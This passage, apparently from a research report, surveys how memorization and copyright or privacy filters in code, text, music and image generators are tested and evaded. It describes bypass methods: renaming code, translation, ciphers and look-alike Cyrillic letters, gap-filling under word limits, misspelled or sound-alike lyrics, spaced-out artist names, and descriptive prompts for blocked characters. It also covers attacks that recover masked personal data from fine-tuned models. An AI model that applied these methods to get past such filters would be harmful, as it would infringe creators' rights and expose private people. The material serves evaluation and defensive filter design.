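When placeholders replace the names in code, a line that adds up rainfall can look the same as one that adds up test scores. Names are often the most distinctive part of a short piece of code, so removing them makes accidental matches much more likely. A filter that uses placeholders therefore needs a longer match before it blocks anything.

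### How clone detection grades copied code

Software engineers call similar pieces of code clones. They usually sort clones into four types, which *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) describes as textual, lexical, syntactic and semantic similarity. The price example can illustrate each one:

| Type of clone | Example | What a comparison has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: different layout or comments | `for(i=0;i<n;i++) total+=price[i]; // add up` | Ignore layout and comments |
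| Type 2: also different names or values | `for (j = 0; j < nombre; j++) somme += prix[j];` | Ignore names and values |
| Type 3: also some statements added, removed or changed | `for (j = 0; j < nombre; j++) { if (prix[j] > 0) somme += prix[j]; }` | Tolerate gaps between matching parts |
| Type 4: same function, different structure | `while (n > 0) total += price[--n];` | Compare what the programs do |

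The choice of clone type can determine the result of a memorization test. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) counted only Type 1 clones, on the grounds that a verbatim copy is stronger evidence of memorization. The French *Quake* function would not count under that rule.

Plagiarism checkers for student programs have long dealt with renaming. One of them, JPlag, leaves out the names and converts each program into a series of symbols for its grammatical elements, such as "start of loop" or "assignment". It then looks for runs of symbols that occur in both programs and reports the share of each program that these runs cover.

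Another method, Winnowing, compares programs without parsing the code. It removes spaces and comments, divides the remaining text into short overlapping pieces, and converts each piece into a number called a hash. Within each group of neighbouring hashes it keeps only the smallest, and these form the program's fingerprint. Changing a name affects only the hashes of pieces that contain it, so two fingerprints can still overlap heavily even if no long run of text matches.

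In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) compared Winnowing with OLMoTrace, which searches a model's training data for exact runs of text. They took fragments of public code, replaced some frequent words with random strings, and searched 100,000 files for the source. A method scored 100% for a fragment if it ranked the right file first, 50% if it ranked it second, and so on. For 60-token fragments, Winnowing averaged 84% and OLMoTrace 44%. The comparison slightly favours Winnowing, because only about half the fragments in Winnowing's test had replaced words. With seven-token fragments, which seldom contain a replaced word, OLMoTrace did better.

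Winnowing's average score over all fragment lengths fell only from 66% to 62% when the chance of replacing each frequent word rose from 10% to 60%. But the procedure never replaced short or infrequent words, so even at 60% it changed less than renaming everything would.

### Where structural comparison stops working

In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) tested how much code can be rewritten before JPlag no longer detects the copying. They rewrote open-source Python projects using Copilot's agent mode, in which a model edits files and runs programs by itself. The agents could see the original code, so the experiment measures the comparison method, not the models' memory.

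In one project, the researchers asked five models to rewrite each line with new names but keep the arrangement of files. The median JPlag similarity to the original was 64%. When they asked for a completely new design, the median fell to 22%. The models varied in how thoroughly they followed the instructions, with similarity under the first request ranging from 16% to more than 99%.

The researchers then requested 54 new designs across six projects. JPlag scored 22 of them at or below 10.5%, the highest similarity it found between rewrites of unrelated projects. Scores also varied widely between identical attempts. One model rewrote the same project three times under the same instructions and scored 48%, 2% and 39%. Anyone who wanted a low score could run the model a few times and publish the lowest-scoring version. A low JPlag score is therefore weak evidence that code is independent, although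 a high score is good evidence of copying.

Newer methods also struggle with restructured code. In *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), an agent turned each project into a description of its behaviour and then rebuilt it without access to the original code, sometimes in another programming language. The best method that could handle every pair of projects scored a related pair higher than an unrelated one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For rewrites within Java, it reached 83%. It makes errors partly because independent programs for the same task resemble each other. Two photo editors, for example, need many of the same functions.

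### Whether renamed copies still get through

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the Copilot experiment on a current assistant with its filter switched on, so outsiders can't tell from published evidence whether the French version of the *Quake* function would still get through. GitHub may have improved the matching since 2022, and the models now follow instructions about style much better.

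Research on models without filters suggests that the problem remains. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) looked for training code that models reproduce in a different form without being asked to change it. The researchers gave four open models the first line of a function and the code before it, and let the models write the rest. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the new function on about ten inputs, and the researchers counted the two as equivalent if at least 80% of the results matched.

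A capable model might write an equivalent function without having memorized anything. The researchers therefore gave the same prompts to a closely related model, usually an earlier version that had not yet trained on that code, and excluded functions that this model could also reproduce. Depending on the model and programming language, 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions remained and had a BLEU score below 0.75. In one case, OLMo-3-32B reproduced values that the original programmer had assigned to particular cities, but in code with a different structure. The BLEU score was 0.26, yet 80% of the results matched, compared with none for the earlier model.

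Text comparison missed 92% of the functions that behaved like the training code. Of the functions it flagged, 67% did not behave like the original, and often shared only standard phrases or comments with it. The rates for memorized functions may be somewhat too high, because the later models had more training and might have been better at programming. The researchers also selected functions with distinctive logic, so the rates don't apply to code in general. The rates don't measure how many outputs would pass Copilot's filter, since a function with a low BLEU score can still contain 150 matching characters.

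*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that ChatGPT's output closely matched code under share-alike licences in at most 3.35% of cases. Some of the matching programs printed the same messages as the originals but had small changes that made them easier to read. Giving ChatGPT more of the surrounding code increased the similarity. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) points out that people who program with a general chatbot have no option to block public code.

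The best-known complaint from a programmer is also about a near copy. In 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, said that Copilot had produced large pieces of his code without naming him or the licence, although he had turned on the filter. DevClass, a software news site, reported that he had typed only a short comment asking for a routine to transpose a sparse matrix, and that even the comments in Copilot's suggestion closely matched his own. Copilot's inventor, Alex Graveley, replied that the code was "Similar, but different." The differences may well explain why the filter didn't block the code, but they don't settle whether it was a copy.

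Testing a current assistant would take little work, and the model wouldn't need to have memorized anything. A tester could give the assistant a long function with a permissive licence from an old public repository and ask it to write the function out in an empty file, both unchanged and with new names. If the filter always blocks the unchanged version but never the renamed one, it is still matching strings. The file should be empty because Copilot's filter also checks the code around a suggestion, so having the original function nearby could trigger a match by itself.

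## Testing translation, encoding and redaction

A function with new variable names keeps the original's operators and constants. A translated page may share only names and a few related words with the reference text, and an encoded page may share nothing. A redacted page keeps most of the original words but few long runs of them.

### Translation: what the OWL study measured

Whether translation gets a book past a filter depends partly on how well models can recall the book across languages.

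Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, tested this on 20 English novels, half of them in the public domain. They matched passages from the originals with the same passages in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also searched for published translations in Sesotho, Yoruba, Setswana, Tahitian, Maithili and Malagasy, found none, and made new versions with translation software. The resulting dataset has 3,154 passages in ten languages, typically about 50 tokens long in English. Roughly half contain one character's name and the rest contain none.

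The researchers gave the passages to OpenAI's GPT-4o and a range of open models, with three tasks:

1. Name the book and its author.
2. Fill in the character's name after the researchers have masked it.
3. Continue the passage from its first half, in the same language. They left out the new translations here, because there was no published text to compare with the answer.

They scored the continuations with ChrF++, which measures how much two texts overlap in short runs of characters and words, on a scale from 0 to 100. As a control, they repeated the tasks with English books published in 2024.

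| Task | English originals | Published translations | New translations | 2024 books (average of models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the source, average of models | 63.8% | 47.2% | 36.5% | 0.1% |
| The same with the character's name masked | 33.6% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Name the source, GPT-4o | 92.3% | 83.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% |
| Fill in the masked name, GPT-4o | 38.6% | 19.7% | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Continue the passage, Llama 3.1 70B (ChrF++) | 25.4 | 20.4 | Not tested | 18.7 |

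GPT-4o named the source of 69% of the passages in languages where the researchers could find no existing translation of the book, so it was probably using what it had learned in other languages. But much of this ability depends on names, and a name like Darcy often stays the same in translation. When the researchers masked the character's name, the models' average score on new translations fell from 36.5% to 6.7%. Shuffling all the words lowered scores by only 3 to 8 percentage points, so a model can identify a book without recalling any of its sentences. Some books are recognizable even without names. The best model identified 70% of the newly translated passages from *Alice in Wonderland* that contained no character's name.

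Filling in a missing name requires more specific knowledge. GPT-4o scored 6.3% on new translations, which is low but well above the control. Wrong answers were sometimes names from the culture of the passage's language. For example, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Ataturk" for a passage from *1984* where the missing name was Winston.

The continuation task is the closest to regurgitation, and its results are the weakest. Llama scored 20.4 on published translations, barely above the 18.7 that models averaged on books they had never seen, and scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable. OWL provides good evidence that models can identify a translated book, but little evidence that they can recite one. However, the models it tested are now old, and larger ones did better. In English, the share of masked names filled in correctly rose from 8.5% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model to 33.1% for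 the largest.

### Two ways to produce a translated page

A model can produce a French page of an English novel by reciting a French edition it has memorized, or by recalling the English text and translating it while writing. A filter that holds the French edition can block the recited page by string matching, but a fresh translation matches no edition, and its wording may change with each attempt.

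A tester can distinguish the two by comparing the answer with every published translation. A long identical run suggests that the model has memorized that translation. If there is no such run but the answer follows the original sentence by sentence, the model has probably translated it. Testers can avoid the problem by choosing a language with no published translation, as Srivastava and colleagues did. The team's results for Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese could reflect either kind of recall, because they found all the English originals and published translations in LibGen, a pirate library that may have been in the models' training data.

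None of the OWL tasks requires a model to recite an English passage in another language, which would get the passage past an English-only output filter. To measure this, a tester has to request the translation directly and should also request the English text. If the model refuses or fails to recite the passage in English but produces it in French, the safeguard depends on the language.

For personal data, translating the prompt may be enough, because an email address is the same in every language. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* gave seven open models the 200 tokens that came before a piece of personal data, in English and in four other languages. The researchers searched the web for 200 of the translated prompts for each type of data and found no exact copies. Llama 3.2 3B correctly completed 548 Twitter handles with English prompts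 and 501 with Italian prompts, while its count for phone numbers fell from 388 to 103. GPT-J 6B, which was trained mostly on English, had much larger drops, from 726 email addresses to 114 and from 495 phone numbers to 16.

Some handles and email addresses can be guessed from a person's name, so phone numbers are more convincing evidence of memorization. The four multilingual models produced 18% to 29% as many correct phone numbers from French, Italian and Spanish prompts as from English ones. The figure was much lower for German prompts, partly because the models seldom answered them with a phone number.

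### How much survives translation back

The earlier literal translation of Austen's sentence from French back into English contains 15 of her 23 words, but never more than five in a row. "Acknowledged" has become "recognized" and "be in want of" has become "need". The irony survives because it depends on what the sentence claims, but a joke that depends on sound is usually lost. In *Alice in Wonderland*, the Mock Turtle explains a teacher's nickname by saying, "We called him Tortoise because he taught us". Literal translation into French and back loses the pun on "taught us", giving something like "We called him Turtle because he was teaching us".

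Published translations are often freer than literal ones. Srivastava and colleagues matched them with the originals by having GPT-4o translate them back into English, and accepted pairs with a BLEU score as low as 5 out of 100. That is 0.05 on the scale used earlier for near copies, where Ippolito and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.75. Although 0.05 is the minimum rather than the average, it suggests that a correct translation can share very few phrases with the original after being translated back.

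Translating an answer back and then running an ordinary string-matching filter will therefore miss many translated copies. These copies still give readers the order of events, the dialogue and most of the imagery, and the author's rights cover translations too. Finding them requires comparing meaning across languages.

### Encoding: exact text in another form

An encoding can move each letter along the alphabet, as in the earlier example, or it can spell words backwards or write each character as a number. Unlike a translation, an encoding loses no information if the model makes no mistakes.

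String matching compares the numbers that computers use to store characters, so even a change that readers can't see may defeat it. The Cyrillic letter "а" looks like the Latin "a" on most screens, but computers store it as a different number. Austen's sentence contains nine a's, and replacing them with the Cyrillic letter leaves no unchanged run longer than 27 characters, far short of Copilot's 150.

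Spacing can have the same effect. If a model puts a space after every letter, a filter that compares words finds only one-letter words. Deleting all spaces from both texts before comparing them helps, but reducing double spaces to single ones doesn't.

A filter can also undo any code it has been programmed to recognize. It can try all 25 ways to shift the English alphabet. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to substitute one letter for another, too many to try, so the filter can instead number the letters of each passage in order of first appearance. This turns both "truth" and its shifted form, "usvui", into 1-2-3-1-4. The method works for any code that always replaces a given letter with the same symbol. Because many unrelated words share a pattern, the filter needs a longer match, just as it does when it replaces variable names with placeholders. A rule that changes from one letter to the next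 also defeats this method.

How much text a reader recovers depends on how accurately the model applies the code. Language models usually process a common word as one token, so to shift its letters they have to work out the spelling first. Suppose a model gets each letter right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 92 letters of Austen's sentence are right is:

0.99⁹² ≈ 40%

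At 99% accuracy per character, a 2,000-word chapter of about 8,000 letters would contain about 80 errors. These would hardly bother a reader, who can easily correct a word like "universallz". An error in a phone number is worse, because the reader can't detect it from the other digits. At the same accuracy, a ten-digit number would be entirely correct about 90% of the time.

Encoding may also make recall harder, because the text the model has to continue looks less and less like its training data as it writes. Just putting the prompt in capital letters cut PaLM 540B's recitations by about two thirds, and a cipher is a much bigger change. A model that reasons before it answers might avoid this problem by recalling the plain text in its reasoning and encoding it afterwards. A filter that checks only the final answer would then never check the plain text.

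The closest evidence comes from chatbots' hidden instructions, which researchers have extracted in encoded form despite filters that checked for matching n-grams. Those instructions are part of the model's input, so the model only has to copy them, not recall them from training. A test on memorized text should therefore measure encoding and recall separately. The tester can supply a public-domain passage and ask the model to encode it, then ask for a passage of similar length from memory, both encoded and in plain text. If the model encodes the supplied passage correctly and recites the memorized one in plain text, but fails to produce the memorized one in encoded form, then the encoding is interfering with recall.

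Srivastava and colleagues also tested the English passages after converting them to speech. The audio version of GPT-4o named the source of up to 75.5% of the passages and filled in up to 15.9% of the masked names. The model could therefore use what it had learned from text even when the passage was given as audio, although its answers were still ordinary text.

### Redaction in the answer

A model can also write out a passage with some words missing. Leaving out only the names may not get the passage past a filter. The second sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, has 48 words and no names, so it would still match. Dialogue that names a speaker in every line is easier to hide this way. Gaps at regular intervals are more reliable, for the same reason that regular word changes are.

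Anyone who owns the novel can put the names back, and many readers could do so from memory. Identifying a private person from anonymized text takes more work, but AI agents can now do much of it. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had fifteen language model configurations try to identify the people in anonymized interview transcripts. Without web search, the open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of them. When a search result mentioned the right person, identification succeeded more than 88% of the time.

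The researchers also masked entities in a sample of the transcripts. For 85.3% of them, at least one attacker configuration still succeeded, so any single configuration would have a lower success rate. Some configurations named nobody when instructed to protect privacy, but had still retrieved the right person in up to 62% of transcripts. A test that checks only the final answer for names would wrongly give them a perfect score.

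### Filling gaps in the prompt

When the user supplies a passage with gaps, the model needs to write only the missing words. Microsoft's protected-material service has a limit of 11 words for song lyrics. The first verse of "Amazing Grace", a hymn from 1779, has 26 words and can stand in for a protected song:

> Amazing ____! how sweet the ____
> That saved a ____ like me!
> I once was ____, but now am ____,
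> Was ____, but now I ____.

The answer is "grace, sound, wretch, lost, found, blind, see".

| | Reciting the verse | Filling the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the answer | 26 | 7 |
| Longest run that matches the verse | 26 words | 1 word |
| Over the 11-word limit? | Yes | No |
| Words the reader has at the end | 26 | 26 |

The user already had 19 of the 26 words, so this answer reveals much less than a recitation would. But small answers can add up. If a model gave the next 11 words each time, three answers would cover the whole verse. *Pride and Prejudice*, at about 122,000 words, would take about 11,000 answers, which is a lot for a person to request but not for a program.

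A filter can catch both methods if it puts the model's words back into the user's text before comparing, much as Copilot combines a suggestion with the code around it. This conflicts with an earlier idea for reducing false positives, ignoring the user's text, because a filter that does so will miss the filled gaps. However, a filter that combines the prompt and the answer will sometimes block a student filling in a worksheet on a poem.

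### Name-cloze tests on novels

Researchers use gap filling to find out which books a model has learned, especially when the company reveals neither the training data nor the token probabilities. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) introduced the name-cloze test for this purpose in *Speak, Memory*. They drew 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name and no other names. They masked the name and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to supply it.

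One of the researchers tried the same task using only the passages and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, would have been right 0.6% of the time. The models did far better on famous books:

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% | 13% |
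| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% |

These scores are among the highest. GPT-4 averaged 24% on novels published before 1923 and 24% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3% on bestsellers and 2% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. For older books, scores rose with the number of web pages that quoted them. A filter test that uses only Austen and Harry Potter is therefore a poor guide to less famous novels, which the model may be unable to recite in any form.

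A correct name does not always mean the model has memorized the passage. A model that recognizes Wonderland from a mention of the Mock Turtle can answer "Alice" every time and will usually be right. Srivastava and colleagues point out that such common names are overrepresented in the original test, so they chose a more even mix of characters for OWL. *ANIMASK* (2026) used a name-cloze test to check that models had not memorized a set of stories. The researchers reviewed every suspicious result by hand and found no memorization, but they replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names.

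The number of masked names also affects scores. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on passages from scientific papers and found that they did better with one name masked than with all names masked. Even with all names masked, models scored higher on papers from their training data than on other papers, by about 10% for newer models. Testers should therefore mask the same number of names when comparing models or books.

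Wrong answers can also contain traces of memorized books. When GPT-4 gave a wrong name, that name was about four times as likely to be associated with the books it had memorized best as with those it had memorized least. Chang and colleagues conclude that material from memorized books carries over into what the models write about other stories.

### Recovering masked personal data

A model's ability to fill in a redacted name is dangerous when an organization publishes a redacted medical or court record but trains the model on the original, because the name may be the only secret in the record. Someone who has a passage from a novel with one name missing gains little from learning the name.

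Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, tested this with versions of GPT-2. They further trained the models on European court cases, the Enron emails and online reviews of healthcare providers, and then tried to recover masked names. Their method has four steps:

1. If the record has other gaps, fill them with guesses from a public model.
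2. Have the target model continue the text before the gap many times, and collect 64 names from its answers.
3. Put each name into the gap and calculate the model's perplexity for the whole passage.
4. Choose the name with the lowest perplexity.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For a text of n tokens, where qᵢ is the probability of token i given everything before it:

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(−1/n)

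The third step uses the words after the gap, which a simple continuation ignores. If a sentence reads "The shipment for ____ was delivered to 1234 Elm Street", the address may be the best clue to the name. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large, including a separate test in which the attacker already had a list of 100 candidates:

| Method | Court cases | Company emails | Healthcare reviews |
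|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text before the gap | 5.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Compare 64 names using the whole passage | 18.3% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Choose from a list of 100 candidates | 70.1% | 50.5% | 28.3% |

Guessing from the list would succeed 1% of the time. The model had the same success rate on court cases when the researchers had masked the personal data before training it. Redaction therefore worked only when it covered the training data as well as the published copy, so that the model had not learned the missing names.

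Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, improved the method and applied it to newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave the model the whole masked text and asked it to repeat the text with the gaps filled. After several attempts, they collected the candidates and ranked them by comparing the trained model with the public model it was based on:

score = L ÷ (L₀ + b) − 1

L is the trained model's average loss (the logarithm of the perplexity) from the gap onwards. L₀ is the same loss for the public model, and b is a constant chosen for each model. The candidate with the lowest score is chosen. Dividing by L₀ reduces the advantage of common names. Suppose b is zero. "John" has a loss of 2.0 in the trained model and 2.1 in the public one, while "Aurelia" has a loss of 2.4 in the trained model and 4.0 in the public one. "John" has the lower loss after training, but "Aurelia" has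 the lower score, −0.40 against −0.05, because training made it much more likely.

This method recovered 11% to 33% of the masked items, depending on the model and the data. Asking the model directly for the missing item recovered 0.6% to 13%. The researchers believe this rate was lower partly because refusal training led the models to decline some requests. A request to repeat a text looks more harmless than a request for someone's name.

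These rates apply to models that had recently been trained further on the records, not to general chatbots. The attackers could also obtain token probabilities, which many services don't provide. The Enron emails are also public, so a model may have learned them before the experiment. Furukawa and Oprea avoided this problem in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) by inserting invented personal data into medical and legal conversations. They varied what the attacker knew, from only a person's name to the full redacted record, and found that even limited knowledge of the person's situation could make the attack substantially more successful.

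A model may also be close to the right answer when it fills a gap incorrectly. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri hid the last ten tokens of training passages and counted how many were not the model's first choice. They recovered some endings that had one or two such tokens by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a second model.

Satvaty and colleagues describe entity-level memorization, a standard that suits such short answers better than a length threshold. It occurs when a model is given some of the names and facts from a training text and outputs others that belonged with them. To test for it, a tester needs the original records and should include invented records as controls.

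Diffusion language models, a newer type, are designed to fill gaps. They start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps, in any order. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one of the same size on the same data, including the Enron emails. They then gave each model the text that came before 3,000 email addresses. With up to 10,000 attempts per address, the ordinary model had at least an even chance of producing each of 213 addresses, compared with only 16 for the diffusion model. But the missing address always came at the end of the text, which suits ordinary models. A fairer test of gap filling would also supply the words after the address.

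## Testing music, image and video systems

A language model has to write a novel in an altered form to get it past an output filter. With a music, image or video generator, the user may only need to alter the prompt, because many of these systems check the prompt's text but the copy appears in the sound or picture. For example, if a music generator accepts misspelled lyrics and sings them to the original tune, a filter that checks only the lyrics can't detect the tune.

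### Suno's checks on lyrics and uploads

Suno turns lyrics and a short style description into a complete song. If a user enters the lyrics of a well-known English song, Suno refuses with a message that they contain copyrighted material. Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) found in *Bob's Confetti* that this check did not flag any exact lyrics in Mandarin or Cantonese.

We Rave You's *Journalist exposes how easy it is to bypass Suno’s copyright safeguards* (2026) describes tests by Terrence O'Brien, a reporter for The Verge, in which minor misspellings got English lyrics past Suno's check. O'Brien also uploaded famous recordings, which Suno can use as the basis for a new song. Changing the tempo or adding noise got them past a separate audio check, and O'Brien could then reverse the changes inside Suno. According to heise's *Suno*, lesser-known songs sometimes passed with no changes, and Suno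 apparently checks audio only when users upload it, not when they export the result. These uploads are evidence of weak matching but not of memorization, because the user supplied the recording.

### Lyrics that sound like the original

Roh and colleagues replaced lyrics with words that sound similar but mean something else. Their title comes from Eminem's "Lose Yourself", in which they changed "mom's spaghetti" to "Bob's confetti". They also tested "Jingle Bells", a public-domain song from 1857:

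| Original | Sound-alike |
|---|---|
| Dashing through the snow | Flashing through the glow |
| In a one-horse open sleigh | In a fun-horse open tray |

The new words keep most of the syllables, stresses and rhymes. In their main experiment, the researchers gave Suno three altered versions of each of 11 songs, in English, Korean or a mixture. AudioJudge, an AI judge based on an audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared each result with the original recording. The reported similarity, averaged over melody, rhythm and harmony, was 91% for sound-alikes, 42.2% for paraphrases that kept the meaning but not the sound, and 13.7% for random lyrics.

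The results for individual songs vary much more than the 91% suggests. In this table, the two middle columns compare the altered lyrics with the original ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last column averages the scores for melody, rhythm and harmony:

| Song | Similar sound | Similar meaning | Similar music |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gentleman" (PSY) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 95% |
| "Gangnam Style" (PSY) | 0.97 | 0.81 and 1.00 (two versions) | 91% |
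| "APT" (Rosé and Bruno Mars) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 91% |
| "HUMBLE" (Kendrick Lamar) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 90% |
| "DNA" (Kendrick Lamar) | 0.84 | 0.67 | 88% |
| "Can't Help Falling in Love" (Elvis Presley) | 0.79 | 0.47 | 87% |
| "DOPE" (BTS) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 84% |
| "Lose Yourself" (Eminem) | 0.87 | 0.63 | 63% |
| "We Will Rock You" (Queen) | 0.73 | 0.54 | 53% |
| "Espresso" (Sabrina Carpenter) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 46% |
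| "Let It Be" (The Beatles) | 0.86 | 0.36 | 45% |

The 11 songs average 76%, and the researchers don't explain why their headline figure is higher. The four K-pop songs average 90% and the other seven 68%, but the K-pop lyrics had changed the least in meaning. In three sample prompts that the researchers examined separately, 60% of the distinct words across the two versions appeared in both. So the experiment can't fully separate the effect of similar sounds from the effect of unchanged words. "Can't Help Falling in Love" is better evidence for the effect of sound because its meaning changed a lot, although its new version still kept several lines intact.

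The rhythm scores are also hard to interpret. Anyone who sang the sound-alike lyrics would reproduce some of the original rhythm, because the user has supplied its syllables and stresses. Melody is stronger evidence of memorization, since the prompt contained no notes. Sound-alikes scored 90% for both melody and rhythm, while paraphrases scored 60% for melody and 13% for rhythm, so the difference was much smaller for melody. The comparison groups were also small, with eight songs made from paraphrases and six from random words.

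The researchers tested YuE, an openly available music model, with exact lyrics instead of sound-alikes. Its melodies scored 85% or more for five of six English songs, even when some of the requested styles didn't suit the song. The sixth, "Lose Yourself", scored 40%. Suno scored 99% and 90% when given the exact lyrics of two Cantonese songs. These results are good evidence that lyrics can lead a model to reproduce a memorized tune, but they don't show that YuE responds similarly to sound-alikes.

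Roh and colleagues also gave sound-alike lyrics to Veo 3, Google's video generator, without describing any scene. For "Lose Yourself", it produced a male rapper in a hoodie in a dim urban setting, much like the original music video. The exact lyrics produced an even closer match, and the voice and rhythm also resembled the recording. But a hoodie and a dark street would suit many rap videos, so to show that Veo had memorized this one, a tester would need to compare the result with videos made from new rap lyrics.

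### How the model might find the song

The researchers looked for an explanation in YuE's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They averaged the embeddings of all the words in each set of lyrics and compared the averages for the original and altered versions:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two averages, a · b is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

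Over 13 sets of lyrics, the average similarity was 0.90 in YuE but 0.71 in Sentence-BERT, a model designed to compare meanings. Roh and colleagues conclude that YuE represents lyrics mainly by their sound and rhythm, so nonsense that sounds like the lyrics can retrieve the song.

The numbers don't establish this. Cosine similarities from two different models aren't on a common scale, and the researchers don't report what YuE gives for unrelated lyrics. If unrelated lyrics scored 0.85, a score of 0.90 would mean little. An average of word embeddings also ignores word order, so it can't represent a rhythm, and the unchanged words would raise the similarity anyway. The embeddings also come from YuE, but Suno produced the sound-alike songs.

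Similarity in the sound of the lyrics did not reliably predict musical similarity, though sound may still be an important cue. Across the 11 songs, correlations between the two ranged from only 0.24 to 0.40, and none was statistically significant. "Let It Be" had more similar-sounding lyrics than "HUMBLE" but half the musical similarity. The number of copies of each song in Suno's training data may matter more, but outsiders can't check it.

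### What human listeners heard

AudioJudge scored generated songs 65 to 92 out of 100 when it compared them with the right original, and 12 to 30 when it compared them with a different song. It can therefore identify which song an output resembles, but measuring how closely the output copies that song is harder.

Fifteen people also rated how similar songs from YuE were to the originals, from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("almost identical"), and were told to ignore the words. For exact lyrics, the median rating was about 3.7 in Mandarin and 2.9 in English. For paraphrased lyrics, it was between 1.6 and 1.8 in all three languages tested. The listeners confirmed that exact lyrics bring the music closer to the original, but their ratings for exact English lyrics were near the middle of the scale, well below what AudioJudge's melody scores suggested.

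None of them rated a sound-alike, so the 91% comes entirely from automatic scores. A more convincing test would play people songs made from sound-alikes and songs made from new lyrics in the same style, without telling them which was which.

### Altered artist names in the labels' lawsuits

Record companies had already used lyrics to get familiar tunes from Suno and another music generator, Udio, before suing both in June 2024. 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued* quotes them as saying they described each song's decade, topic, genre and artist. In an example from Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*, the labels entered the lyrics of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" with a description of 1950s rock and roll. They say Suno's song closely matched the original's distinctive rhythm and melodic shape.

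Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, responded that the service doesn't let users refer to specific artists, according to ABC News' *Music record labels sue AI song-generators Suno and Udio for copyright infringement*. In the case against Udio, the labels used a prompt that spelled Mariah Carey's name with a space after each letter, along with her lyrics and a description of her voice. Udio produced a song whose melody they call virtually identical to most of the passage they compared. They also put Michael Bublé's surname, without its accent, among words describing his music. Udio attributed earlier imitations of Carey to a user exploiting a bug, which it said it had since fixed. To test whether the spacing defeated a name filter, the labels would also have to report what happened with the name spelled normally.

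The labels supplied the lyrics, so their examples are evidence about melody and vocal style, not about whether the models had memorized the words. Suno and Udio replied that the labels had not alleged any identical output. Requiring identical output is much like exact matching for text, because a new recording of the same melody would not count. The results may be out of date for Suno, which launched new models in September 2026 (Axios, *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, 2026).

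### Characters that the prompt never names

An image generator can draw Mario in thousands of poses not found in any existing picture, so a filter can't just look for copies of one image. Blocking the name is easier. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works for 50 well-known characters. When the prompt included the name, an open model called Playground v2.5 produced about 30 of them recognizably. When the prompt was a 60-word description without the name, it produced up to 24. Sometimes two ordinary words were enough, and a request for a video-game plumber consistently produced Mario. DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time, refused requests that named the characters but still drew some of them from descriptions.

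The researchers also tested two ways to steer Playground away from a character. A language model can rewrite the prompt to describe someone different, or the system can add a negative prompt, which lists things the image should not contain:

| Safeguard when the user names the character | Recognizable characters out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Negative prompt with the name | 24 |
| Negative prompt with the name and ten related words | 21 |
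| Rewritten prompt | 14 |
| Rewritten prompt and the longer negative prompt | 4 |

The images from the last method still fitted the general request, such as a cartoon mouse. But the system has to know which character the user has in mind to write a suitable negative prompt, and He and colleagues assumed that it did. In a separate test, two detectors correctly classified 93% and 95% of prompts, and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of harmless ones.

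Newer commercial systems have the same weakness. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 image generators in March 2026 with 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. The researchers work for Sony, which owns a lot of intellectual property of this kind. On average, about 50% of prompts that named the subject produced a recognizable image, compared with 27% to 28% of prompts that only described it.

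The three strictest systems, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused about 80% of the prompts with names. They refused prompts with descriptions only a fifth to a half as often. About 15% to 20% of the prompts with names produced recognizable images, mostly of logos, and so did a similar share of the prompts with descriptions. Refusing names thus seems to have removed the advantage of using a name, but users could still get many characters by describing them.

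Some of the descriptions contained strong hints. The one for Apple's logo mentioned a bitten fruit and a technology company based in California. An automatic checker decided which images were recognizable, and it tended to find characters and logos that weren't there, so the true rates could be lower.

### Scrambled names in Sora 2

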